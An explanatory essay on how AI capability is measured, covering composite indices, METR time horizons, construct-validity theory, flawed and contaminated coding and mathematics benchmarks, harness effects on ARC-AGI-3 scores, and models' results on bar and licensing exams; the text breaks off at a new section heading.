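# The validity of competing measures of AI capability

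## What is a proxy for AI capability, and what makes one valid?

AI capability is what an AI model can do, for example solve an equation, repair a program or carry out a piece of research. Nobody can observe it directly, so researchers, companies and governments infer it from proxies, such as the share of test questions a model answers correctly, the exams it passes or the length of the tasks it can finish. They then use these proxies to rank models and plot trends.

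Different proxies can give very different pictures of the same progress. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one number. The best score among public models has risen nearly linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year according to Epoch AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which grows exponentially. This is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

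Anthropic released two versions of its model Claude, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, ten weeks apart. The score on Epoch's index rose only modestly between them, from 150 to 155. But the time horizon more than doubled, from 293 minutes to 719, according to the METR figures that Lewis (2026) gives in *General capability*.

Neither figure is a mistake. Epoch AI notes that five points on its index corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon when the index launched. How much more capable the model became remains open. Even the straight line depends on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi summarises a METR investigation at Anthropic that estimated progress since October 2025 at about twice the earlier pace. The change shows clearly only when the graph includes unreleased models.

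### From a score to useful work

Most of the vocabulary comes from psychologists, who faced this problem long before AI researchers did. A *construct* is a quantity that people can't observe directly and have to infer, such as mathematical ability. A *proxy* is an observable measure that stands in for a construct. *Reliability* is how consistent a measure's results are across repeated runs or different draws of questions. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines *construct validity* as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about what it is supposed to measure.

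Reliability is easier to quantify than validity, but the uncertainty can be large. A METR note on the limits of time horizons (2026) cites an earlier estimate for Opus 4.5 of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The note's author, who co-wrote the original paper, has no idea whether the true value is nearer 3.5 hours or 6.5. Even a perfectly repeatable score can measure the wrong thing, and more runs of the same test will not reveal the problem.

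Lewis points out that every proxy needs two inferences, one from the score to the thing tested and another from the thing tested to what people care about. GSM8K, for example, is a set of grade-school mathematics word problems, and a program marks each short answer by checking that it exactly matches the correct one. If a model gets nine in ten right, someone might infer from the score that it is good at mathematics. Concluding that it can take over an engineer's calculations or a family's tax return also requires the second inference, from skill to useful work.

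These inferences fail for different reasons. If the problems and their answers were in the model's training data, the score may reflect memory rather than skill. Even a skilled model may be little help with the tax return, because much of that job is working out which rules apply and noticing that a receipt is missing. Testing on fresh, unpublished problems would address only the first of these failures.

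### The evidence for validity

*Content validity* concerns whether a test's questions cover the construct in sensible proportions, and whether its marking counts the right things as errors. GSM8K has no proofs and no geometry beyond school level, so it covers only a small part of mathematics. Bean and colleagues give a less obvious example in AIME, an American competition that pupils sit without a calculator. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable, so a benchmark that reuses its questions cannot test how well a model handles large numbers, which language models struggle with. Time horizons have also had a gap, because the tasks behind them are mostly self-contained software problems that a program can mark, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR added more open-ended work for the update that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues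 (2026) published as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

*Convergent validity* is agreement between measures of the same construct. If GSM8K measures mathematical skill, models that do well on it should also do well on mathematics tests that different people wrote in a different format. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) pools several sets of mathematics problems into a single scale, which makes sense only if the sets measure roughly the same thing. Agreement is weaker evidence when the measures overlap. Epoch publishes both a general capabilities index and a mathematics version, and every benchmark in the mathematics version also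 feeds the general index, so some of the correlation between them comes from the shared benchmarks.

Word problems test reading as well as arithmetic, so a mathematics benchmark that uses them needs *discriminant validity*. Its scores should correlate more strongly with other mathematics scores than with scores for something else, such as obeying formatting instructions. If the two correlations are equally strong, the benchmark may not be measuring mathematics specifically. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed require an output format that can itself be difficult for models, and they recommend testing the formatting skill separately and allowing retries. Discriminant validity is hard to show for language models because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most of the others.

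*Criterion validity*, which concerns the step from skill to work, is how well a measure predicts an outcome that people care about for its own sake. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, imagines someone choosing a language model to fill in tax forms because of its reasoning score. They would first have to check that models with higher scores fill in the forms better. A measure that otherwise looks sound can fail such a check. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses company data to argue that forecasts based on METR's horizon greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that models can finish at OpenAI and Google. Even if he is right, the horizon could still be a good measure of skill at tidy software problems.

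### What exactly is valid?

The idea of construct validity goes back to a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. A test of a construct like reasoning can't be checked against an outside standard, the way a ruler can be checked against a metal bar. So they proposed defining the construct by its place in a "nomological network", a web of statements about how constructs relate to each other and to things one can observe. Freiesleben applies this approach to reasoning, using a standard theory of human abilities. According to the theory, reasoning should show in tasks such as continuing a number sequence, and should rise with working memory. Freiesleben adds that it should have little to do with emotional intelligence. Researchers then look for that pattern in the scores.

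Suppose the pattern does not appear, and a model scores very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, as some studies suggest can happen. Then either the test is bad or the theory is wrong for this kind of test-taker, and the correlations alone cannot show which. Freiesleben would suspect the benchmark first, since benchmark design is still a new field. That is reasonable but uncertain, because the theory describes people, and he accepts that reasoning may relate differently to other abilities in a language model.

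Samuel Messick argued in 1989 that validity belongs to a particular interpretation and use of a test score, not to the test itself. For example, the evidence supports METR's interpretation of an eight-hour time horizon as a measure of the difficulty of the software tasks that a model completes half the time. It doesn't support interpreting the same number to mean that AI can now do a professional's working day. METR rejects that interpretation because real jobs are messier than its tasks and because the people it timed came to each task without the background that an employee has.

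Michael Kane turned this view into a working method. The person who wants to use a score writes out the whole chain of reasoning from the raw result to the decision, states what each step assumes, and tests the assumptions, beginning with the doubtful ones. For a firm that wants to hand tax calculations to a model on the strength of GSM8K, the chain might look like this:

| Step in the argument | What it assumes | How to test it |
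|---|---|---|
| The model answered 90% of the problems correctly | The marking program recognises a correct answer in any reasonable form | Mark a sample by hand |
| It would do about as well on other problems of this kind | It did not memorise these ones, and the wording does not matter much | Write new problems and rephrase old ones |
| It is good at mathematics | Word problems go together with the rest of the subject | Try algebra, proofs and arithmetic with large numbers |
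| It can do the firm's tax calculations | The job needs little beyond mathematics | Give it past returns and have an accountant check them |

Most published scores come with evidence for the top of such a table, while the claims people make from them sit at the bottom.

Denny Borsboom and his colleagues rejected these accounts in 2004, arguing that a test is valid only if the construct exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Even large correlations do not show this. Freiesleben thinks this standard is too demanding for language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have an internal attribute called "reasoning". He prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account to those of Messick and Kane, who he thinks say too little about what the construct is. Kane grants that theoretical constructs usually need the kind of network Cronbach and Meehl describe, so the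 approaches can be combined. Designing a mathematics benchmark requires a theory of mathematical ability, while Kane's table is more useful for deciding whether to believe a headline about such a benchmark.

### The proxies in use

Five kinds of proxy are common in arguments about AI progress. The most familiar is the benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of problems that a model gets right. People treat this score as a measure of the ability given in the benchmark's name or description, such as multi-step mathematical reasoning for GSM8K.

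A credential proxy is a result that would help qualify a person, such as a pass on a medical licensing exam, or a comparison with a human qualification, such as a doctorate. It is meant to show that a model has the competence that the qualification indicates in a person. This assumes *measurement invariance*, meaning that the test relates to the ability in the same way in people and in models.

A composite index combines an AI model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI's index covers 41 benchmarks and uses a statistical model from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that puts AI models' capability and benchmarks' difficulty on one scale. Epoch likens the index to an IQ test and intends it to capture a broad capability that is useful across many tasks.

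Time horizons convert task success into human working time by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. METR's note describes models' time horizons as "the amount of serial human labor they can replace" at a 50% success rate. The horizons do not measure how long the models themselves spend on a task.

Economic outcomes, such as revenue from AI, hours saved and changes in employment, are proxies for the value or disruption that AI brings. Lewis considers them perhaps the least bad summary because they are closest to what people care about, though they depend on prices, products and working habits as well as a model's ability.

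### What the number is for

How good a proxy has to be depends on what it is used for. *Ranking* models is the least demanding use. It requires that more capable models usually score higher, and that the scores are precise enough to separate the models being compared. Opus 4.6 beats Opus 4.5 on both the index and the time horizon, and Epoch's 90% intervals for the two models do not overlap. The order is much less certain near the top of the table, where Epoch gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5 and Claude Opus 5 a score of 161.6, each with an interval about six points wide.

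*Measuring the size of a gain* also requires a unit that means the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale, as a degree Celsius means the same difference in temperature at 10 degrees and at 30. A mathematics score may not work this way. Going from 40% to 50% may take a much smaller improvement in skill than going from 85% to 95%, or a much larger one. Epoch maintains that a ten-point rise in its index should in theory be equally impressive at any level. Lewis replies that the modelling assumptions create those equal steps. The index and the horizon do differ on size, since a five-point rise and a doubling give very different impressions of how big the step to Opus 4.6 was.

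A measure can be useful for *forecasting* despite some faults that would ruin a ranking. METR's note treats the slope of the long-run trend as the important result, and that slope hardly depends on whether GPT-2, a model from 2019, had a horizon of half a second or three seconds. Errors that grow along the scale matter more. For most of its longer tasks, METR has estimated how long humans would take rather than timing them. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of the note's author, has pointed out that if those estimates are consistently too long or too short, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. Forecasting also requires a scale that extends beyond the abilities of current models, and by May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

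## Do benchmarks measure the abilities they are named after?

Bean and colleagues reviewed how well the papers presenting 445 benchmarks justify treating the score as a measure of the named ability.

They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, the latest from 2024. A keyword search for benchmarks of language models left 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened out irrelevant papers, and 29 experts read the remaining 522 and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, an expert filled in a questionnaire on what the benchmark was meant to measure, where its questions came from, how it scored answers and what the paper claimed. A second expert repeated the work for 46 papers. Agreement between the first and second experts, corrected for chance, was only 0.52 on a scale where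 1 is perfect, so the percentages are approximate.

Most papers (78.2%) defined the ability they were testing, but 47.8% of the definitions were for concepts that people define in different ways, such as harmlessness. The questions in a benchmark are a sample of all the questions someone could ask about the ability. In 55.2% of benchmarks, researchers chose at least some questions to cover a planned range of tasks, and in 17.1% they drew some at random. But 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to get, and another 27.0% did so in part. Only 16.0% reported error bars or statistical tests when comparing models. About half (53.4%) gave some evidence that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to.

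These numbers describe what papers report, and a benchmark can be sound even if its paper never argues that it is. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and it stops in 2024. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, a 2026 survey of benchmark design, found that the share of new benchmarks testing agents (models that act over many steps) has since risen by at least 15 percentage points.

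Bean and colleagues end with eight recommendations, which they try out on GSM8K, the set of school word problems:

| Recommendation | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|
| Define the ability and its parts | Clear about its scope, but does not separate reading from reasoning |
| Measure only that ability | Also requires arithmetic, so a model with a calculator has an advantage |
| Choose representative questions | Writers worked from varied prompts, but there are no reworded versions |
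| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | All the questions were new |
| Prepare for contamination | No hidden questions, and models do noticeably worse on a new set of similar problems |
| Use statistics to compare models | Many questions, and results from several runs |
| Analyse the errors | No analysis |
| Argue for the benchmark's validity | Explains how it improves on older sets, but not how word problems relate to logical reasoning in general |

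They conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but that problems arise when people treat it as a test of logical reasoning.

### Two ways to miss the target

A benchmark can leave out part of an ability, or its score can depend on something other than that ability. OpenAI found both faults in versions of SWE-bench, which tests whether models can repair and extend real software. Each task gives the model a project's code and a description of a bug or missing feature, and hidden tests check the model's solution.

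SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 from 1,699 that engineers had checked. Developers came to report scores on it routinely when they launched models, but in the six months to early 2026 the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

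Most of these flaws made the score depend on something other than programming skill. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One task is to make a diagramming tool read Python's type hints. Its tests require a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests checked for things that were missing from the description. For example, one description covers a single bug in a mathematics library, while the tests cover three.

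The 59.4% error rate applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it picked because o3 kept failing them. That comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If models could pass those only by luck or memory, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best models were already at 81%. The apparent slowdown in AI progress may have been mostly a limit of the test. The audit also provides little evidence about tests that are too lenient, since o3 would have passed many of the tasks that had them and OpenAI would not have looked at those.

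OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, and then audited that benchmark too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents working with a researcher found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken (27.4%), while human engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated the true share at about 30% and withdrew its advice.

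This time some tests left out part of the ability by checking only part of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Broken tasks can therefore raise a score as well as lower it. The best model passed 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro, although only about 70% of the tasks are sound, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. The total alone is not enough to calculate its real success rate.

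Even expert review can miss many errors. Specialists wrote and checked the problems in FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics questions, and Epoch AI estimated from a second review of a random sample that about 1 in 20 had errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out in June, and *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, or 42% of the original 350. If each error made the official answer wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 58% on the old version.

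### Training on the test

*Contamination* occurs when a model's training data include a benchmark's questions or answers. It is hard to avoid with SWE-bench because the tasks come from public projects whose code and release notes are widely available online. OpenAI tested for it by having GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task over up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce some of the solutions or descriptions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the exact change to the code when given only a task's ID number.

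Contamination makes the narrow tests worse measures of ability. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it had memorized the parameter from a later version of the software. An equally skilled model that hadn't memorized it would probably have failed.

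None of this shows how much of a model's score comes from memory. One way to find out is to write new questions of the same kind, which is how other researchers found the drop on GSM8K. Another is to correct the answer key, as *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) did for a test in which models decide which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence. A model that had memorised the old answers should do worse under the new key. On the 211 items whose answers changed, GPT-5.5 gained credit for 190 and lost it for 5. It had probably seen the public test, but it was not simply repeating the old answers.

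Keeping the questions secret helps only partly. Bean and colleagues point out that developers can overfit to a benchmark without training on it, by keeping whichever techniques raise the score. Secrecy also depends on who has access. Most of FrontierMath is private, but OpenAI funded it and has exclusive access to part of it.

### Choosing which results to publish

Companies also choose which results to publish. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its current flagship model, reports the model's highest score across all levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers. Scores vary from run to run, so picking the best of several tends to overstate a model's ability, even if nobody means to mislead.

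The page changed after publication. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that *Fortune* compared archived copies and found five altered figures. The FrontierMath score of a rival model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, dropped from 87.8% to 78% and then settled at 83%. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use the word "benchmaxxing" for re-running tests under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI replied that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch because the model and the test settings are still changing. He would like companies to say what changed when they revise a figure.

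The revisions show that a small gap between two models' scores means little. The hardest tier of FrontierMath has 41 private problems, so Fable 5.1's fall of almost ten points amounts to four problems. A model that can solve 85% of such problems could easily score anywhere from 74% to 96% on a set that small, depending on which problems are in it. The revisions don't prove bad faith, and a few favoured Anthropic.

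### One model, two scores

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two very different scores for it on the same day. Both were for ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. Models have to work out the rules and the goal, and they score higher the fewer moves they need compared with people. Astra scored 62.7% with one harness, the software that manages things like a model's tools and memory during a test, and 99.9% with another.

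The *Standard* harness is a minimal interface that is the same for every company's model, and the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The *Provider Adapter* harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the history when it gets long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each level of reasoning effort:

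| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra does far better at the lowest setting with the Provider Adapter than at the highest setting without it.

ARC Prize thinks the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness allows a like-for-like comparison between companies. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and believes a future AGI should succeed under the Standard harness's conditions. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. ARC Prize now reports both results, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. It points out that the games have fixed rules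 and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, so even a perfect score would leave much of what people mean by general intelligence untested.

OpenAI had set out its view two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It found that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. As a result, Sol repeatedly had to work out the game again. Changing both settings raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argues that tests should let its models keep their earlier reasoning, because it trains them to use that reasoning and sells them with the feature on.

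ARC Prize originally kept custom harnesses off its official leaderboard because they can contain human ingenuity. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. This is a good reason to exclude a harness with strategies for particular games, but a much weaker reason to exclude OpenAI's settings, which do not target ARC-AGI-3 and are available to any developer.

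OpenAI is right that a model never takes a test without some harness, and 99.9% is the more relevant number for someone who wants to know what Astra can do as a product. But it is the wrong number for measuring progress since Sol, because Sol's 7.8% comes from the Standard harness. OpenAI's launch table puts the two scores side by side and mentions only in a footnote that Astra's harness was different. The like-for-like comparison, as TNW noted, is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a huge improvement. Comparing different companies' models is harder, because a shared harness may not be equally fair to all of them. A model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning may lose more without that reasoning than a model trained to keep good notes.

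### Do rankings survive the flaws?

Benchmarks still have advantages over looser judgements of what a model can do. They are repeatable. Epoch AI, for instance, publishes its FrontierMath prompt, time limits and code, so it can give the next model the same test under the same conditions. People can also find and fix errors in benchmarks, and OpenAI thinks this is getting easier because models can now help with the checking.

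Defenders can also argue that flaws that distort the scores may not change how the models rank. A fair amount of evidence supports this. When Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, scores rose across the board but the rankings stayed similar, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). *BigO(Bench)* (2025) notes that when researchers added stricter tests to HumanEval, a popular coding benchmark, pass rates fell by as much as 19.3–28.9%, but the rankings barely changed and the few swaps were between models that had nearly tied.

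The most detailed figures come from image recognition. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) corrected wrong labels in a set of difficult images and re-scored 103 models. The best model's score rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. The old and new rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.90, where 1 means an identical order, so roughly one pair of models in twenty swapped places. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that rewording questions lowered language models' accuracy but largely preserved their order. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports almost no change in rankings from translation errors, but its evidence is weaker because it predicted the error-free scores with a statistical model instead of fixing the translations and retesting.

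This evidence supports the overall ranking of a long list of models more than the order at the top of a leaderboard. Among 103 models of very different quality, most pairs are too far apart for a few bad labels to change their order. The leading models, which people most want to rank, are often close together. Bad labels can also change other conclusions even when the ranking stays the same. In the same image study, a group of 22 models appeared to do 3.7 points worse on hard images than their results on ordinary images would predict, but did 2.1 points better than predicted once the labels were corrected.

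Rankings hold up when a flaw affects all models about equally, but flaws don't always do so. *Position* (2025) tested seven small open models on 20 variations of each question and found that the original wording raised some models' scores and lowered others', enough to change their order in places. *BigO(Bench)* mentions that stronger models may also gain an advantage by learning an answer key's systematic mistakes from their training data and getting credit for repeating them. Contamination can change the order too. OpenAI found evidence that models which had seen a SWE-bench Verified problem in training were more likely to pass its flawed tests, so a model that had memorised more answers could outrank one that was better at programming.

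## What does passing a human examination show about a model?

A person's pass in a professional exam is evidence of more than the exam tests. The Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers, lasts twelve hours and can only sample what a lawyer needs to know. But candidates have usually spent at least seven years in higher education before they sit it, as Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) note in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*. Their teachers have marked their essays, argued with them in class and failed some of their classmates. New doctors also work under senior colleagues, who can see how they deal with a frightened patient or an incomplete record. The exam only has to test what this education and supervision have not already covered.

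A credential can be informative even if studying for it teaches nothing useful. The economist Michael Spence showed this in 1973 with an example. Less able workers are worth 1 to an employer and more able workers are worth 2, but the employer can't tell them apart. The employer pays 2 to anyone with a credential that requires *y* units of education, and 1 to everyone else. Each unit costs a less able worker 1, in money and effort, and a more able worker only 0.5. The credential raises pay by 1, so it is worth getting for less able workers if *y* is less than 1, and for more able workers if *y* is less than 2. If *y* is between 1 and 2, only the more able workers get it, and the employer is right to pay them more. If education cost everyone the same, either both groups would get the credential or neither would, so it wouldn't help the employer tell them apart.

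Language models don't meet Spence's condition. Running a model on the bar exam is cheap, and it costs no more for a model that would be a bad lawyer. Training is expensive, but there is no reason to think it costs more for a model that is good at exams and bad at legal work, the kind the signal would have to screen out. A model also hasn't earned a degree or completed a period of supervised practice.

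The exam is still useful as a sample of questions. A candidate who does well on 200 new questions would probably do well on another 200, and the same is true of a model, provided that the questions are new to it. This supports a conclusion about bar exam questions, but a conclusion about legal work requires other evidence.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The best-known claim about a model passing a human exam came in March 2023, when OpenAI launched GPT-4 and said it had scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam. The exam is scored out of 400, with half the points for multiple-choice questions and half for six essays and two longer tasks, such as drafting a memo from a file of documents. GPT-4 scored about 298. Pass marks range from 260 in states such as Alabama and Minnesota to 273 in Arizona, so it would have passed everywhere the exam is used.

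The top 10% is a different matter. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, kept the score and changed the people he compared it with:

| Compared with | Percentile, whole exam | Percentile, essays and tasks |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | about 90th | 69th |
| July candidates in Illinois | 68th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th or 48th | 15th |

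The organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, so the first two rows rely on charts that Illinois released for its own, similar exam. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. The median February candidate scored the equivalent of 264, against 282 in July, so the same score of 298 has a much higher percentile in February.

About 23% of July candidates nationally are also repeating the exam. No chart leaves them out, so Martínez assumed that first-time scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. First-time candidates average 143.8 on the multiple-choice half, and the examiners scale the essays to match, which gives a mean of 287.6 for the whole exam. He worked out the spread from New York's pass mark and pass rate. If *x* is the pass mark, *μ* the mean and *z* the point on a standard bell curve below which the failing share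 of candidates lies, the standard deviation is

σ = (*x* − *μ*) / *z*

His results imply a standard deviation of about 34 points. GPT-4 scored 10.4 points above the mean, or about 0.3 standard deviations. In a normal distribution, 62% of scores fall below that point.

To compare GPT-4 with people who had passed, he removed everyone who scored below 270, the most common pass mark. Out of every 100 first-time candidates, 62 score below GPT-4, but 31 of those 62 fail. GPT-4 therefore scores higher than 31 of the 69 who pass, or 45%. His tables give this figure, but the abstract gives the 48th percentile, which the same method produces for a score of 300.

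The 15th percentile for essays is less certain. Martínez had no data on how individuals did on both halves of the exam, so he removed everyone with an essay score below 135, including people who passed because their multiple-choice scores made up for weak essays. He expects the error to even out between the two halves, but GPT-4 would have beaten those people on essays, so its true percentile is probably somewhat higher.

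Martínez also questions the essay score. Official graders use a detailed rubric, train, and practise on 30 essays until their marks agree. Two of the paper's own authors, a law professor and an attorney, marked GPT-4's essays by comparing them with good answers that Maryland had published without their marks. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reproduce the official process. They say they marked conservatively and that outside lawyers who looked at samples gave equal or higher marks. They also gave GPT-4 each part of an essay question separately, because it wrote fuller answers that way. Small marking errors would change the percentile a lot. According to Martínez, GPT-4 would drop below the 5th percentile of people who passed if its essays deserved nine points fewer.

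The multiple-choice result is more reliable. When Martínez repeated that part, GPT-4 got 75.6% correct, almost the same as the original 75.7%. But the percentile still depends on the prompt. GPT-4 got 70.9% when simply asked to answer, which would put it at the 48th percentile of those who passed, and 79.5% when the prompt included worked examples, which would put it at the 82nd.

Two of the original researchers, Daniel Katz and Michael Bommarito, rejected an early version of the criticism. In Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), they defended the 90th percentile as conservative because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and compared it with candidates from before the pandemic, whose education had not suffered. Neither reason accounts for the fact that most February candidates had failed before. But they planned to clear up misunderstandings in the final paper, where they conclude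 that GPT-4 passed.

That conclusion stands, and Martínez agrees that the essay marks would have to be wildly wrong to turn a 298 into a fail. The percentile was always a weaker claim, because states use the bar exam to divide candidates at a pass mark, and someone who expects to pass comfortably has little reason to aim for 330. A percentile also needs a comparison group that suits the claim. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* quotes Martínez's view that the fairest comparison is generally with first-time candidates, or with people who passed if the claim is about actual lawyers. The headline percentile was roughly twice what it should have been for a claim about actual lawyers.

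### Are exams for people the wrong test?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a broader objection within days of GPT-4's launch. Their AI Snake Oil post, *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, begins with contamination. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from the programming site Codeforces from before 5 September 2021, but none that they tried from after 12 September. Its training data ended that month. OpenAI had checked other exams for contamination by searching the training data for three random 50-character pieces of each question, which would miss a question with the names and numbers changed.

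This objection is weaker against the bar result than against most of the others. The essay questions came from the July 2022 exam, ten months after the training data ended, and according to a footnote in the post itself, the bar exam was the one case where OpenAI had apparently not used a public exam.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object even to an exam with completely new questions. They argue that a model has read so much that it has always seen something similar to the question and can answer it with shallower reasoning than a person needs. A law student who answers a hard question about evidence has probably learned to reason about evidence, and will use that skill at work. A model may have reached the same answer in a way that fails when a client's problem is unlike anything in the textbooks. They add that professional exams put too much weight on subject knowledge, "precisely the thing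 that language models are good at", and too little on practical skills, which are harder to examine.

The first part of this argument is a claim about how models work, and a single exam score cannot confirm or refute it. Researchers can look for evidence, such as whether the questions that are hard for people are also hard for models, using statistical tests from psychology. The second part is about the exams, and Martínez makes the same criticism of the bar exam as a test of human lawyers. Unlike a model, though, a human candidate has an education that makes up for some of the exam's gaps.

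Narayanan and Kapoor wanted researchers to study professionals doing their jobs with AI tools. They also described the idea of ChatGPT replacing professionals as far-fetched, which was a judgement about the models of 2023. The objection to the exams doesn't depend on that judgement and would apply equally to a much better model.

### Licensing exams in 2025 and 2026

Later exams have dealt with some of these problems by using new questions, official examiners and more writing. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) describes how models did on the 2025 entrance exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. The Chamber let the models attempt the exam after the human candidates had finished. Human candidates need a law degree, a pass in an earlier professional exam and five years' experience to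 apply. The models did not have to meet these requirements, and they could look up laws and past rulings, which the human candidates could not.

On the multiple-choice test of legal knowledge, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, got 74%. With the team's search system, it had scored 88.4% on exam papers from previous years, but the team had used those papers to design the system. The jury was not very impressed, and suggested that a person with the same access to the law would have got everything right.

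All three models then failed the written part, where candidates have to decide a case and justify the decision. The pass mark was 50 out of 100, and GPT-4.1 scored 37, Claude 4 Sonnet 30 and the Polish model Bielik 8. No model got any marks for using the right legal provisions, and some of the laws they cited did not exist. Yet the judgments read well enough to mislead even the jury at first. When GPT-4o marked the same three judgments, it gave them 88, 90 and 85.

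A mock Thai bar exam in early 2026 had a better design and tested stronger models. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners wrote new essay questions, and eight models and 42 people preparing for the bar answered them. The researchers copied the models' answers into the same booklets the people used and shuffled the booklets, without telling the examiners that any models were taking part.

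| Candidate | Score out of 30 (pass mark 15) |
|---|---|
| Best human | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 16 |
| Average human | 12.0 |
| Other five models | 8 to 12 |

Three of the eight models and 15 of the 42 people reached the pass mark, although the paper's text counts only two models. The best models therefore scored well above the typical candidate, and neither leaked questions nor favourable marking can explain that. The scores are still rough, because they come from three questions with one main examiner each. When the other examiners re-marked some answers, one gave 1 out of 10 to an answer that the others gave 7 and 8. The marking rules don't cover an answer that reaches the right conclusion without citing the decisive law. A model that scores 16 could easily pass or fail depending on who marks it.

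The marks on individual questions give some support to Narayanan and Kapoor. The models beat the human average on the two questions that Akarajaradwong and colleagues consider more mechanical, but not on the one that required candidates to distinguish two similar partnership rules and apply the right one. Five of the eight models got no more than 2 out of 10 on that question. Gemini got 9, the best mark any model received on any question, so not all language models share the weakness.

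### From medical exams to patients

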